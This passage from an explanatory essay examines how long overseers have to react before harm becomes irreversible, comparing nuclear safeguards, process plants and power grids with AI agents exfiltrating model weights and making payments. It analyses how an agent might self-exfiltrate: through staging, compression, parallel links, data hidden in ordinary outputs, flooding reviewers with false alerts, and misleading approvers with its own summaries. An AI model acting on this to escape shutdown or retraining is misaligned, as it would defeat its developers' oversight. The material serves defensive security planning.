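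The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a state that expects to be caught just as it finishes its bomb may decide not to start. But *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states put more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material than on deterrence through early detection. Opinions also differed on how to define timeliness and whether to improve it or the sensitivity of detection. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), the IAEA in practice gives timeliness less weight than the other part of its inspection goal, which is to establish over an accounting period, usually a year, that no bomb's worth of material is missing.

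The longer accounting period catches slower theft. The timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium) within a short time. A state could instead take small amounts over many months, and each monthly inspection might then find nothing unusual.

The 2022 edition of the glossary keeps the conversion times but changes the meaning of "detection time". The IAEA used to define the term as the longest acceptable delay before detection. It now defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, for example the time from the diversion to the end of that path. Planners use this estimate to decide how often to inspect each state.

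### Process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, a failed pump or valve can let pressure or temperature rise until something bursts. Automatic systems shut the process down when a sensor's reading passes a set limit, called the trip point. *Functional safety* (IEC 61511, 2016), the international standard for these systems, treats them as a supplement to processes that are safe by design.

Engineers call the window the *process safety time*. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, follows a related standard in defining it as the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. The entry adds that the system should respond quickly enough even under worst-case conditions.

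This definition can mislead a designer, because the shutdown system reacts only when the process reaches the trip point. Suppose a cooling pump fails, the temperature takes four minutes to reach the trip point, and the vessel reaches its design limit one minute later. The process safety time is five minutes, but the shutdown has to finish within one minute of the trip. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade journal PTQ, therefore separates the time to trip from the time available for the response. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a note on automatic safety functions, starts the clock at the trip point for a different reason, that nobody may be able to tell when the original failure happened. Both choices resemble starting an agent's window at its first detectable step.

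Kenexis, a consultancy, also finds process safety time only partly helpful for setting requirements and prefers a "maximum equipment response time". Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* explains that car makers have a term similar to process safety time, the "fault tolerant time interval".

A common rule of thumb requires the shutdown to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden explains the other half as an allowance for wear. Valves stick and deposits build up on sensors, so the shutdown becomes slower with age. The rule allows the response time to double, which over ten years means growth of about 7% a year. He finds this rate "disconcertingly high" and suggests assuming 2% a year for sensors and valves in clean conditions, and 0.5% for electrical parts that hardly slow down.

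If the window is 60 seconds, the rule of thumb allows a new system 30 seconds to respond. If the response time grows by 2% a year, it will be 22% longer after ten years, so a new system could take 49 seconds and still respond within the window by then. With growth of 0.5% a year, it could take 57 seconds. Dearden admits that this is not an exact science and recommends remeasuring the response time at intervals.

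Teams that oversee agents have similar reasons to repeat their measurements. A response time from last year's drill may no longer be accurate if an experienced engineer has since left and the number of alerts has doubled.

Specialists disagree about whether a person may be part of the safety function. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* describes a long-running committee dispute over an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button. The company's president, Ed Marszal, argues that this response falls outside the standard's automatic safety systems because it has no automatic loop. Timing alone cannot settle the question, because an operator with minutes to spare may still misread the alarm.

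### Power grids

A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with it. When a short circuit on the line stops the generator from delivering power, the turbine keeps driving it, so its rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the grid. Circuit breakers can disconnect the fault, but if they act too late, the rotor has moved too far ahead to return and the generator loses synchronism. The longest the fault can last without causing this is the *critical clearing time*.

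Engineers can calculate this window with the *equal-area criterion*. Let δ be the angle by which the rotor leads the grid. The generator delivers the electrical power

Pe = Pmax × sin δ

and receives the mechanical power Pm from the turbine. In normal operation the two are equal, at an initial angle δ₀. According to NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, an Indian university course, the turbine takes seconds to adjust while the electrical system changes within milliseconds, so Pm stays practically constant during the fault. The rotor then follows the *swing equation*

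(2H/ω) × d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

where ω is 2π times the grid's frequency. H is the inertia constant, the energy stored in the rotating parts at normal speed divided by the generator's rated power, and its unit is seconds.

During the worst kind of fault, Pe is zero. The rotor accelerates steadily, and after t seconds its angle is

δ = δ₀ + (ω × Pm / 4H) × t²

Suppose the breakers clear the fault at the angle δc, and the line can then carry as much power as before. The generator now delivers more power than it receives, which slows the rotor. This braking lasts only up to the angle δm = π − δ₀. Electrical4U's *Equal Area Criterion* explains that beyond this angle the mechanical power exceeds the electrical power again and the rotor accelerates out of synchronism.

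On a graph of power against angle, the energy that the rotor gains during the fault is the area between Pm and zero, from δ₀ to δc. The energy that braking can remove is the area between the curve Pmax × sin δ and Pm, from δc to δm. The generator can just recover when the two areas are equal:

Pm × (δc − δ₀) = Pmax × (cos δc − cos δm) − Pm × (δm − δc)

The terms with Pm × δc cancel, which leaves

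cos δc = (Pm/Pmax) × (δm − δ₀) + cos δm

Take a generator with an inertia constant of 5 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, running at full load (Pm = 1) with an initial angle of 30 degrees. Since sin 30° is 0.5, Pmax is 2, and δm is 150 degrees. The difference between 150 and 30 degrees is 2.094 radians, so

cos δc = 0.5 × 2.094 − 0.866 = 0.181

and δc is about 79.6 degrees. The rotor can therefore advance by 49.6 degrees, or 0.865 radians. With ω = 314, the factor in front of t² is 314/20 = 15.7, and the critical clearing time is

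t = √(0.865/15.7) ≈ 0.23 seconds

The rotor is light enough for the turbine to push it out of step in a quarter of a second. According to NPTEL, a breaker takes about five or six cycles to open, or 0.10 to 0.12 seconds at 50 Hz. That leaves little more than a tenth of a second to detect the fault and decide to open the breaker. No person can do this, so the grid needs automatic relays, and the machine-speed view is correct in this case.

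A heavier rotor would allow more time. The clearing angle does not depend on inertia, according to NPTEL, but the clearing time grows with the square root of the inertia constant H. Doubling H to 10 seconds would lengthen the window to 0.33 seconds. Halving the load instead would lengthen it to 0.46 seconds, because the rotor would start at 14.5 degrees and the turbine would push it half as hard during the fault. A grid operator can therefore lengthen the window by running the generator below its capacity.

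The calculation simplifies a real grid. The swing equation usually assumes constant input from the turbine, no damping, and a constant voltage inside the generator (Ramachandra Rao and Dharma Rao, 1962, *A Study of the Transient Stability Problem*). For larger networks, *Analytical approximations of critical clearing time* (Roberts et al., 2015) compares several formulas that include different amounts of the network's complexity. These refinements adjust the window, but engineers understand what determines it, and the generator behaves the same way at the next fault.

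### What does not carry over to agents

People who oversee AI agents seldom know the window as well as a grid engineer, who can calculate it from a rotor's inertia, or a vault maker, who can test a door with a torch. Even those measurements do not transfer easily from one site to another. Matter's course gives typical delays for common barriers but requires analysts to use values from their own site. Schwartau found no measured protection times for software. Although a company can measure how long its network takes to transfer a file, it has no way to measure how long an agent will need to find a route that nobody has thought of.

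The other difference is that a rotor does not change its behaviour when engineers install a faster relay. Physical protection and nuclear safeguards offer better guidance here than power grids because they deal with human adversaries, who adapt. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007), another text from the nuclear security course, estimates that a typical facility has hundreds of routes to a target, each of which an intruder can take by force, deceit or stealth. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System* simulates attacks along many routes and lets the critical detection point vary with the scenario. Process plants have also begun to consider deliberate attacks, since the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement to assess security risks.

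Planning for the worst route works if analysts can list every route. They can do this for a building, which has a limited number of doors, walls and ducts. An agent that writes its own programs and combines tools in new ways may use a route that isn't on the list. If that route is faster than the listed ones, the real window for reacting is shorter than the shortest one on the list.

An adversary can also slow the response. Matter tells analysts to consider attacks on sensors and communications, and intruders who lure away or eliminate part of the guard force. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another plant during an inspection, and obstacles that keep inspectors out. An AI agent could similarly flood its reviewers with false alerts. The response time a company measured under normal conditions would then be too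 optimistic.

Insiders are the hardest case for physical protection, because some combination of knowledge, access and authority lets them bypass part of the defences. Schwartau sets them aside in his network example, and Matter's course analyses them by hand on worksheets, without the computer models it uses for outsiders. An AI agent is an insider from its first day, because the company gives it accounts, passwords and tools to do its job. The fence, door and vault in the example above would barely delay an employee with the keys. Similarly, an agent with valid passwords can be delayed only by something its access cannot override, such as a second person's approval or a waiting period before a deletion takes effect.

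## Copying model weights out of a data centre

Sending a large file through a network takes time, even for someone with a valid password. This delay helps to protect a model's *weights*, which are among the most valuable files an AI company owns. OpenAI describes weights as sequences of numbers, stored in one or more files, that training produces. Anyone with these files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it.

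A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machines, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out. The company also can't recall the copy, because whoever holds the files can duplicate them, and deleting one copy doesn't show that no others exist. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, favour hiding a watermark in the weights, which would help investigators trace a stolen copy to its source but not recover it.

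Theft of weights is the standard example of irreversible harm from an agent because a model working inside its developer's data centre might copy its own weights to an outside server and run there, where the developer could no longer retrain it or switch it off. This is still hypothetical as of October 2026. No public report appears to describe an agent taking a developer's secret weights, and what OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face in July was private code. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specific to that threat because they expect defences against foreign spies to cover much of it.

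### Size divided by bandwidth

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the bandwidth, the amount of data the link carries per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-terabyte model as its example. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying the model over a link that carries one billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s) takes 8,000 seconds.

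| Bandwidth | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time left if the response takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | None |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 73 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 9.2 days |

The agent's thinking speed appears nowhere in this sum. The whole transfer is externally paced time.

OpenAI has set itself a response time of roughly an hour. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something concerning. For alerts of the highest priority, the teams on call have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The total could exceed an hour, because detecting the concerning step may take a while,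 and so may the pause itself.

A 2.2 Gbit/s link carries a terabyte in an hour, so this procedure could stop the theft only if the link were slower. At 100 Gbit/s, the agent could send the file 45 times in that hour.

Noticing a problem can take far longer than fixing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but if a theft had gone unnoticed for as long, even a 10 Mbit/s link would have delivered the whole file before anyone reacted.

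### Limits on outbound traffic

A company that cannot respond faster can limit its outgoing bandwidth. To guarantee a response window of length W before a file of size M is fully copied, it has to keep the bandwidth below M/W. For one terabyte and a window of a week, the limit is 13 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its "egress bandwidth controls" restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and experimental, unlike most of its more than 100 new security measures. It expected the limits eventually to become so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would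 find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being noticed. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time defenders would have to stop a theft.

The same protections include a form of blocking review. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. This protects against a stolen password because the thief would also have to deceive the second person.

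Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic lists only people and organisations as attackers. An AI agent that helps to train or run models would have much the same access as a sophisticated insider.

A server's outbound link must be fast enough to carry its answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues note that these answers often total hundreds of gigabytes a day. If the total is one terabyte a day, the average is 93 Mbit/s, and a lower limit on the link would stop some answers from reaching customers.

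The limit has to be higher than the average, because demand has peaks. If a company sets it at twice the average, a thief could use the spare half to copy out a one-terabyte model in a day without delaying customers' answers. If the limit were only 10% above the average, the same theft would take ten days, unless the thief displaced customers' traffic, and customers would soon complain about that. A company that forecasts its traffic well can set a lower limit, and so gain more time than the size of the file alone would suggest.

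A slow link also gives the monitors more chances. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming that the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft on any given day. The thief then completes a transfer of T days unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^T

If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs one day to copy the weights succeeds 98% of the time. One who needs 9.3 days succeeds 83% of the time, and one who needs 200 days succeeds 2% of the time. Treating the days as independent favours the defender, because a monitor that cannot recognise the traffic on the first day may still fail to recognise it on the 200th.

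### Security levels since 2024

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, and defines five security levels. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 5 is for systems that could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

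In a draft published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn level 5 into requirements. They imagine an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

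In the draft, weights stay inside isolated "weight enclaves" within a network that has no connection to the internet. Hardware caps the traffic that can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", so it has to be far stricter than a limit that only gives guards time to react. For a terabyte to take ten years to leave, for example, the cap would have to be about 25 kilobits a second, or roughly 500 words of text a second. That would be enough to send out the plan of an experiment but not to run a popular chatbot.

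With a cap like this, oversight does not have to react quickly. An attempt to copy the weights could go unnoticed for ten years without succeeding, and a faster agent would not finish sooner. However, the cap also prevents the company from moving its own weights over the network. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several distant sites may become infeasible. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than everything the enclave needs to send out. To keep the output small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest measures such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave.

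OpenAI's public statements emphasize isolation more than bandwidth limits. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks and blocked internet access from internal systems by default. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced restricted network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Eleven days later the company added that compromising a single program should no longer be enough to reach the internet from its research network. Neither statement mentions a cap on outgoing traffic. If the isolation failed, the time available to stop a transfer would depend on the bandwidth of whatever connection the agent had found, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

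Anthropic's revised safety policy of 2026 comes with a roadmap that includes "moonshot" projects to achieve unprecedented security. The company calls the roadmap's goals "no hard commitments", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

### Where the window opens and closes

The window for reacting equals the transfer time only if it starts when the first byte leaves the data centre and ends when the last byte does. Other start and end points are defensible and can change the window's length more than tenfold.

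Suppose an agent gains access to a one-terabyte model and spends five hours working out what to do with it. It needs another hour to gather the files in one place, which security teams call *staging*, and then sends them over a 1 Gbit/s link. Once the copy is complete, somebody needs 12 hours to get it running on outside hardware.

| Window opens at | Closes when half the file is outside | Closes when the copy is complete | Closes when the copy runs outside |
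|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 7.1 hours | 8.2 hours | 20.2 hours |
| Start of staging | 2.1 hours | 3.2 hours | 15.2 hours |
| First outbound byte | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 14.2 hours |

Overseers who need three hours to respond are in time in six of these nine cases. Whether the agent's thinking speed matters also depends on when the window is taken to open. If the agent thought a hundred times faster, its five hours of planning would shrink to three minutes, and the window from access to a complete copy would fall from 8.2 hours to 3.3, but the windows that open with the first outbound byte would not change.

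If the window for reacting opens early, overseers have more time, but only if they can tell the agent's first step from normal work. Programs that train or run a model read its weights constantly, so an alarm at every access would nearly always be false. Anthropic's approval procedure helps because an unapproved access stands out. OpenAI tries to notice trouble before the agent acts. Its detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each piece of text it produces and pass anything concerning to more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that all this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers. If the detectors can pick up the agent's plan, the window opens while the agent is still planning, and overseers gain part of that time too.

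A cautious estimate of the time available to react should start at the first outbound byte, since the agent may be able to disguise its earlier steps. Even this estimate may be too long if the alarm depends on unusual traffic volume, because some data will have left before the volume looks unusual.

It is harder to agree on when the window ends. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which supports counting the window until the copy is complete. Their own results weaken that assumption, because a much reduced copy can recover most of its performance through further training, at far lower cost than training a model from scratch. Thieves may therefore have a usable part of the model before the copy is complete, and the company cannot know how much they need.

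The completion of the copy is a better point of no return than the moment the model first runs outside, unless the company knows where the file has gone and can act there quickly. A model that has copied itself out can do nothing until somebody or something runs it, so choosing the later point adds 12 hours to the window in the example. But until the last byte is copied, the overseers can stop the theft by cutting the company's own connection, which may take minutes. Afterwards they have to find the outside server and persuade its owner, or a court in another country, to shut it down before anyone makes a second copy. That could easily add more than 12 hours to the response time.

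Encryption can give defenders more time to respond. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips that run a model to decrypt its weights only inside the chip, and to store the keys where the rest of the computer cannot read them. A thief with a complete encrypted copy then cannot use it without the key. But a 10 Mbit/s link can send a typical 256-bit key in far less than a thousandth of a second. Nobody can react that quickly, so the chip has to make stealing the key impossible.

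Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can intervene, leaks over days or weeks that give a security team a chance to intervene, and leaks over months or years. In the slowest case, newer models may have made the stolen one commercially worthless by the time the copy is complete. Slowness offers less protection against the danger that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections address, which is that a model might help people with basic scientific training to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A model that could do this would remain dangerous even after newer models had made it obsolete.

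### Smaller files, more exits and ordinary-looking traffic

The calculation is also wrong if the stolen file is smaller than the one on the company's disks. Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days. Their full tests, which included repairing the model after compression, used small public models, so it is uncertain how much time a thief would save with the largest models. Other measurements they made suggest that bigger models are easier to compress. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy a thief could still use.

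Bandwidth can be higher than expected too. A company may limit every connection to 10 Mbit/s and believe that copying the weights would take nine days, but if a hundred such connections carry parts of the file at once, the transfer takes 2.2 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The limit has to apply to all connections together, and the company has to know about all of them.

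Limits on what leaves a data centre don't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expects this to become rarer. Many developers also rent computers from cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the providers that host them. If so, the developer's own calculation covers only one of the routes by which the weights could be copied.

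The most serious objection is that stolen data can look like ordinary traffic. A model server sends text to outside users, and an attacker who controls it could hide other data in that text. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) write in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that this channel can be monitored and slowed "but not completely closed". The hidden data would not raise the volume of traffic unusually, so an alarm based on volume would never trigger a response.

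Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the server's answers against those of a separate, trusted server given the same prompts. An uncompromised server's answers should match almost exactly, so hidden data shows up as deviations. In their tests on public models, the method at best limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They calculate that, at this limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

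That figure describes how much data could get past the detector, and it does not guarantee an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, tested its detector with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first answer containing a clearly dangerous deviation. This rule missed the simpler of two simulated attacks on all four models they tried and raised false alarms on nearly every harmless stream of answers. They then built a monitor that gathers weak evidence over many answers. It caught the simpler attack every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms on the harmless streams, but it missed some of the more careful attacks even after 250 answers.

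The attacks that escaped were very slow. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such a leak could be too slow to take a whole model but could still take small secrets. Every defence that relies on the size of the stolen data has this limit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the 2024 framework to the methods and know-how behind AI models, notes that some of this knowledge could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An agent that knows a valuable training trick can send it out in a few sentences. No practical bandwidth limit gives overseers time to react, so they would have to check the message before it leaves.

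## Sending money

A payment order is even shorter than a leaked training trick, since it is little more than an account number and an amount. The same order can leave the payer months to get the money back in one payment system and seconds in another, regardless of the agent's speed.

A payment becomes *final* when the payer loses the legal right to take it back. The payer may still recover the money after that if it is in an account at a bank that is willing to freeze it. In that case, the payment becomes irreversible in practice when the recipient withdraws the money or sends it out of reach.

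### Who can take a payment back

Card payments leave the most time for a reversal. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and that bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank in a *chargeback*. Accepted grounds include fraud, double charges and goods that never arrived. The deadline depends on the card network and the reason for the dispute, but cardholders usually have months. The merchant can contest the claim, and a purchase is harder to dispute if the cardholder told an agent to make it than if a stranger made it.

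The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the network that US banks use for wages, bills and other routine transfers. *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a guide from Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, says a sender can reverse a payment only within five banking days of settlement and only to correct specific errors. Grasshopper Bank's *ACH Reversals* lists these as duplicate payments, wrong amounts, wrong recipients and certain wrong dates. Nacha explains that the reversal must reach the receiving bank within the five days, so starting it on the last evening may be too late. Even if it arrives on time, the receiving bank does not have to process it and may send it back if the account is empty.

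Suppose an agent pays the same bill twice and both payments settle on a Monday. The reversal has to arrive by the following Monday, five banking days later. A company that compares payments with bills once a day will catch the error in time, even if the agent sends a thousand payments a minute. A month has about 21 banking days, so a company that checks only at the end of the month has about a one in four chance of catching an error made on a random day before the deadline.

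A reversal is less useful against deception. If a fraudster persuades the agent to pay a fake bill, the money goes to the intended account in the intended amount, so none of those grounds clearly applies. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes a rule that still lets the sending bank ask for the money back for any reason, provided it covers the receiving bank's losses from complying. The receiving bank may refuse, but it must reply within ten banking days, which gives a thief plenty of time to empty the account. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) dates the duty to reply from April 2025.

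A bank wire is normally final once the receiving bank accepts it. The sender's bank can then request a recall, but it needs the receiving bank's cooperation. Payments on FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, are similarly final once they settle, and a bank that wants one back has to request its return.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make an instant payment available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately put the money back in the payer's account. This protects the payer if a payment gets stuck, but it gives no right to cancel one that has arrived. Euro-area banks have had to offer instant payments to their customers since October 2025, and most banks elsewhere in the EU must follow in 2027.

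Ten seconds is also the longest a transfer may take, and many will be quicker, so a cautious company cannot count on having any of that time to stop one. Once the money arrives, a thief can send it on by the same method, and at ten seconds per transfer it could go through six accounts in a minute.

On a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers, payments go from payer to recipient without a bank. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the payer normally needs the recipient's consent to get the money back. However, the companies that issue some digital tokens can freeze them, and so can an exchange that holds them for a customer.

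Suppose again that an agent pays a bill twice and the recipient doesn't volunteer to return the money. The payer's remaining options depend on when somebody notices.

| Noticed after | Card | ACH | Wire or instant payment | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Dispute the charge | Reverse the payment | Ask the receiving bank | Ask the recipient |
| Three banking days | Dispute the charge | Reverse the payment | Ask, but the money may be gone | Ask the recipient |
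| One month | Dispute the charge | Ask the receiving bank | Ask, with little hope | Ask the recipient |

If the agent may choose how to pay, the company has to plan for the column on the right. Removing that choice could lengthen the time available to reverse a payment from seconds to days or months, without making any monitor faster.

### Money frozen after it has arrived

Asking banks to freeze stolen money works more often than one would expect from the law. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a Recovery Asset Team that makes these requests. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team took up 3,900 cases in 2025, in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%.

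In one of these cases, home buyers received an email that appeared to come from their lawyers and wired more than $449,000 to a thief. The buyers told their bank, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI's team then asked for a freeze, the payment had long been complete, but the full amount was still in the recipient's account.

Freezing an account after one fraudulent payment can also help stop a later one. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while buying a property, and the team had the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier case, the recipient's bank asked the bank in Oregon whether the payment was genuine, and the Oregon bank recalled it. Nobody had to identify the account again, which removed much of the response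 time.

Money is harder to freeze when it is sent across a border. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that in 2025 banks froze 61% of the $833 million at stake in domestic cases. Subtracting these cases from the total leaves 326 international ones, with about $331 million at stake, of which banks froze 52%. The average international case involved about a million dollars, more than four times the domestic average.

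A typical victim is less likely to get their money back than these figures suggest. The team accepts only cases that meet its criteria, and the $679 million is about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the centre in 2025. The FBI's page on domestic cases calls the frozen share a "recovery rate", but a freeze only keeps the money where it is, and the victim still has to get it back from the bank, sometimes through a court.

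Victims who haven't noticed the fraud cannot ask for a freeze. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% did not know they were being cheated. Some had yet to send their largest payments. One was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings. A longer reversal period would not have helped these people until someone told them about the fraud.

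Speed can help a thief by letting them send more payments than a bank can quickly freeze. According to the FBI, a thief who takes over a bank account may send 50 or more ACH payments at once to accounts at several banks. If an employee needs ten minutes to arrange each freeze, fifty payments take more than eight hours to deal with. A fast AI agent could split a sum in the same way, although a bank that automated its freeze requests would remove most of that advantage.

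### Two thefts by the clock

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 used weekends and a public holiday to gain time. On a Thursday evening, Dhaka time, they sent payment orders in the bank's name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it had a dollar account. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, and the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday. Monday was a public holiday for the Lunar New Year in the Philippines, where most of the money that got through had gone.

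An early sign of trouble at the central bank was that a printer stopped producing its usual record of transfers, which staff took for an ordinary fault. Banks abroad examined the transfer orders and stopped much of the money, some of it because of a misspelled name. The rest reached accounts in Manila and left through casinos over several days.

The theft therefore became irreversible well after settlement, when the money moved from the accounts into the casinos. Faster computers would have helped the thieves little, because the banks' closing times determined most of the window. The central bank needed someone who could recognise what the fault meant on a Friday, and someone in Manila with the authority to freeze the accounts before the thieves emptied them.

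A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 left almost no time to react after the transfer. Thieves took more than a billion dollars' worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a Bybit wallet. Bybit had blocking review, in which several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. But the thieves had tampered with the approvers' wallet software, so the approvers saw a routine transfer while they signed an order that handed over control of the wallet.

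The first detectable step was the change to the software, which came before the transfer. Comparing the running program with the original could have revealed it. Once the approvers had signed and the thieves had moved the coins, Bybit could not reverse the transfer itself. It could only trace the money and ask exchanges to freeze whatever passed through them.

Bybit's approvers needed to see what they were really signing, for example on a separate device that decoded the transaction without relying on the wallet's web page. Reacting faster would not have helped them. People who approve an AI agent's payments can have the same problem if the agent writes the summary they rely on. A mistaken or dishonest summary defeats the check, however long they spend on it.

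### Delays and checks added on purpose

Lawmakers can also lengthen the window. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a British bank must normally deliver an electronic payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), HM Treasury let banks hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. Weekends can make this much longer than the 72-hour delay that news reports often describe. A bank can hold a payment ordered on a Friday morning until the end of the following Thursday.

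The bank may delay a payment only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by somebody other than the payer. By the same deadline, it must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs. The power covers payments in pounds within the United Kingdom.

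If a criminal tricks an AI agent into paying a fake supplier, the bank can hold the payment while it calls the company. But if the agent mistakenly adds three zeros when paying a genuine bill, the bank can't use this power because nobody has committed fraud, even though the loss could be just as large.

Honest payers bear some of the cost of a delay. The bank must refund any charges and interest a customer owes because of it, even if the payment turns out to be fraudulent and never goes through. But the UK government decided against compensation for missed opportunities, such as the profit on an investment the customer could not buy in time.

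The government estimated that between 2.7 and 16.4 million payments raise a fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. The Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an independent review of the estimate, reports that the government considered 0.12% most likely. At that rate, a company that makes a thousand typical payments a day would see about one alert a day. Banks don't have to hold every flagged payment, so fewer payments should be delayed.

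The same estimate puts the net benefit of the power at £87.7 million, of which £86.3 million comes from banks reimbursing fewer victims and £1.4 million from fees that victims no longer pay. It doesn't include the cost of delaying honest payments. The RPC had asked for a fuller account of this risk, and the government answered that the conditions on using the power would keep the number of affected payments very small. Small and medium-sized businesses can opt out of the delays if their bank agrees, but they then lose this protection if their agent falls for a scam.

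There is still little evidence on how the delays have worked. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied a related British rule, which since October 2024 has required banks to reimburse many people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks responded with more checks, which added friction mainly to riskier payments, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, but use of Britain's fast payment system continued to grow.

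Losses from the scams in the study fell by £73 million a year. Annual losses from similar scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of that rise came from fraudsters changing their methods, but most of the people it interviewed believed some of it did. An agent that looks for the easiest way to move money might also switch to sending it abroad.

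Reimbursement does not lengthen the window for reversing the payment. When a bank compensates a victim, the thief still has the original sum and the banks bear the loss. The share of losses that banks reimbursed rose from 54% to 65% after the rule took effect.
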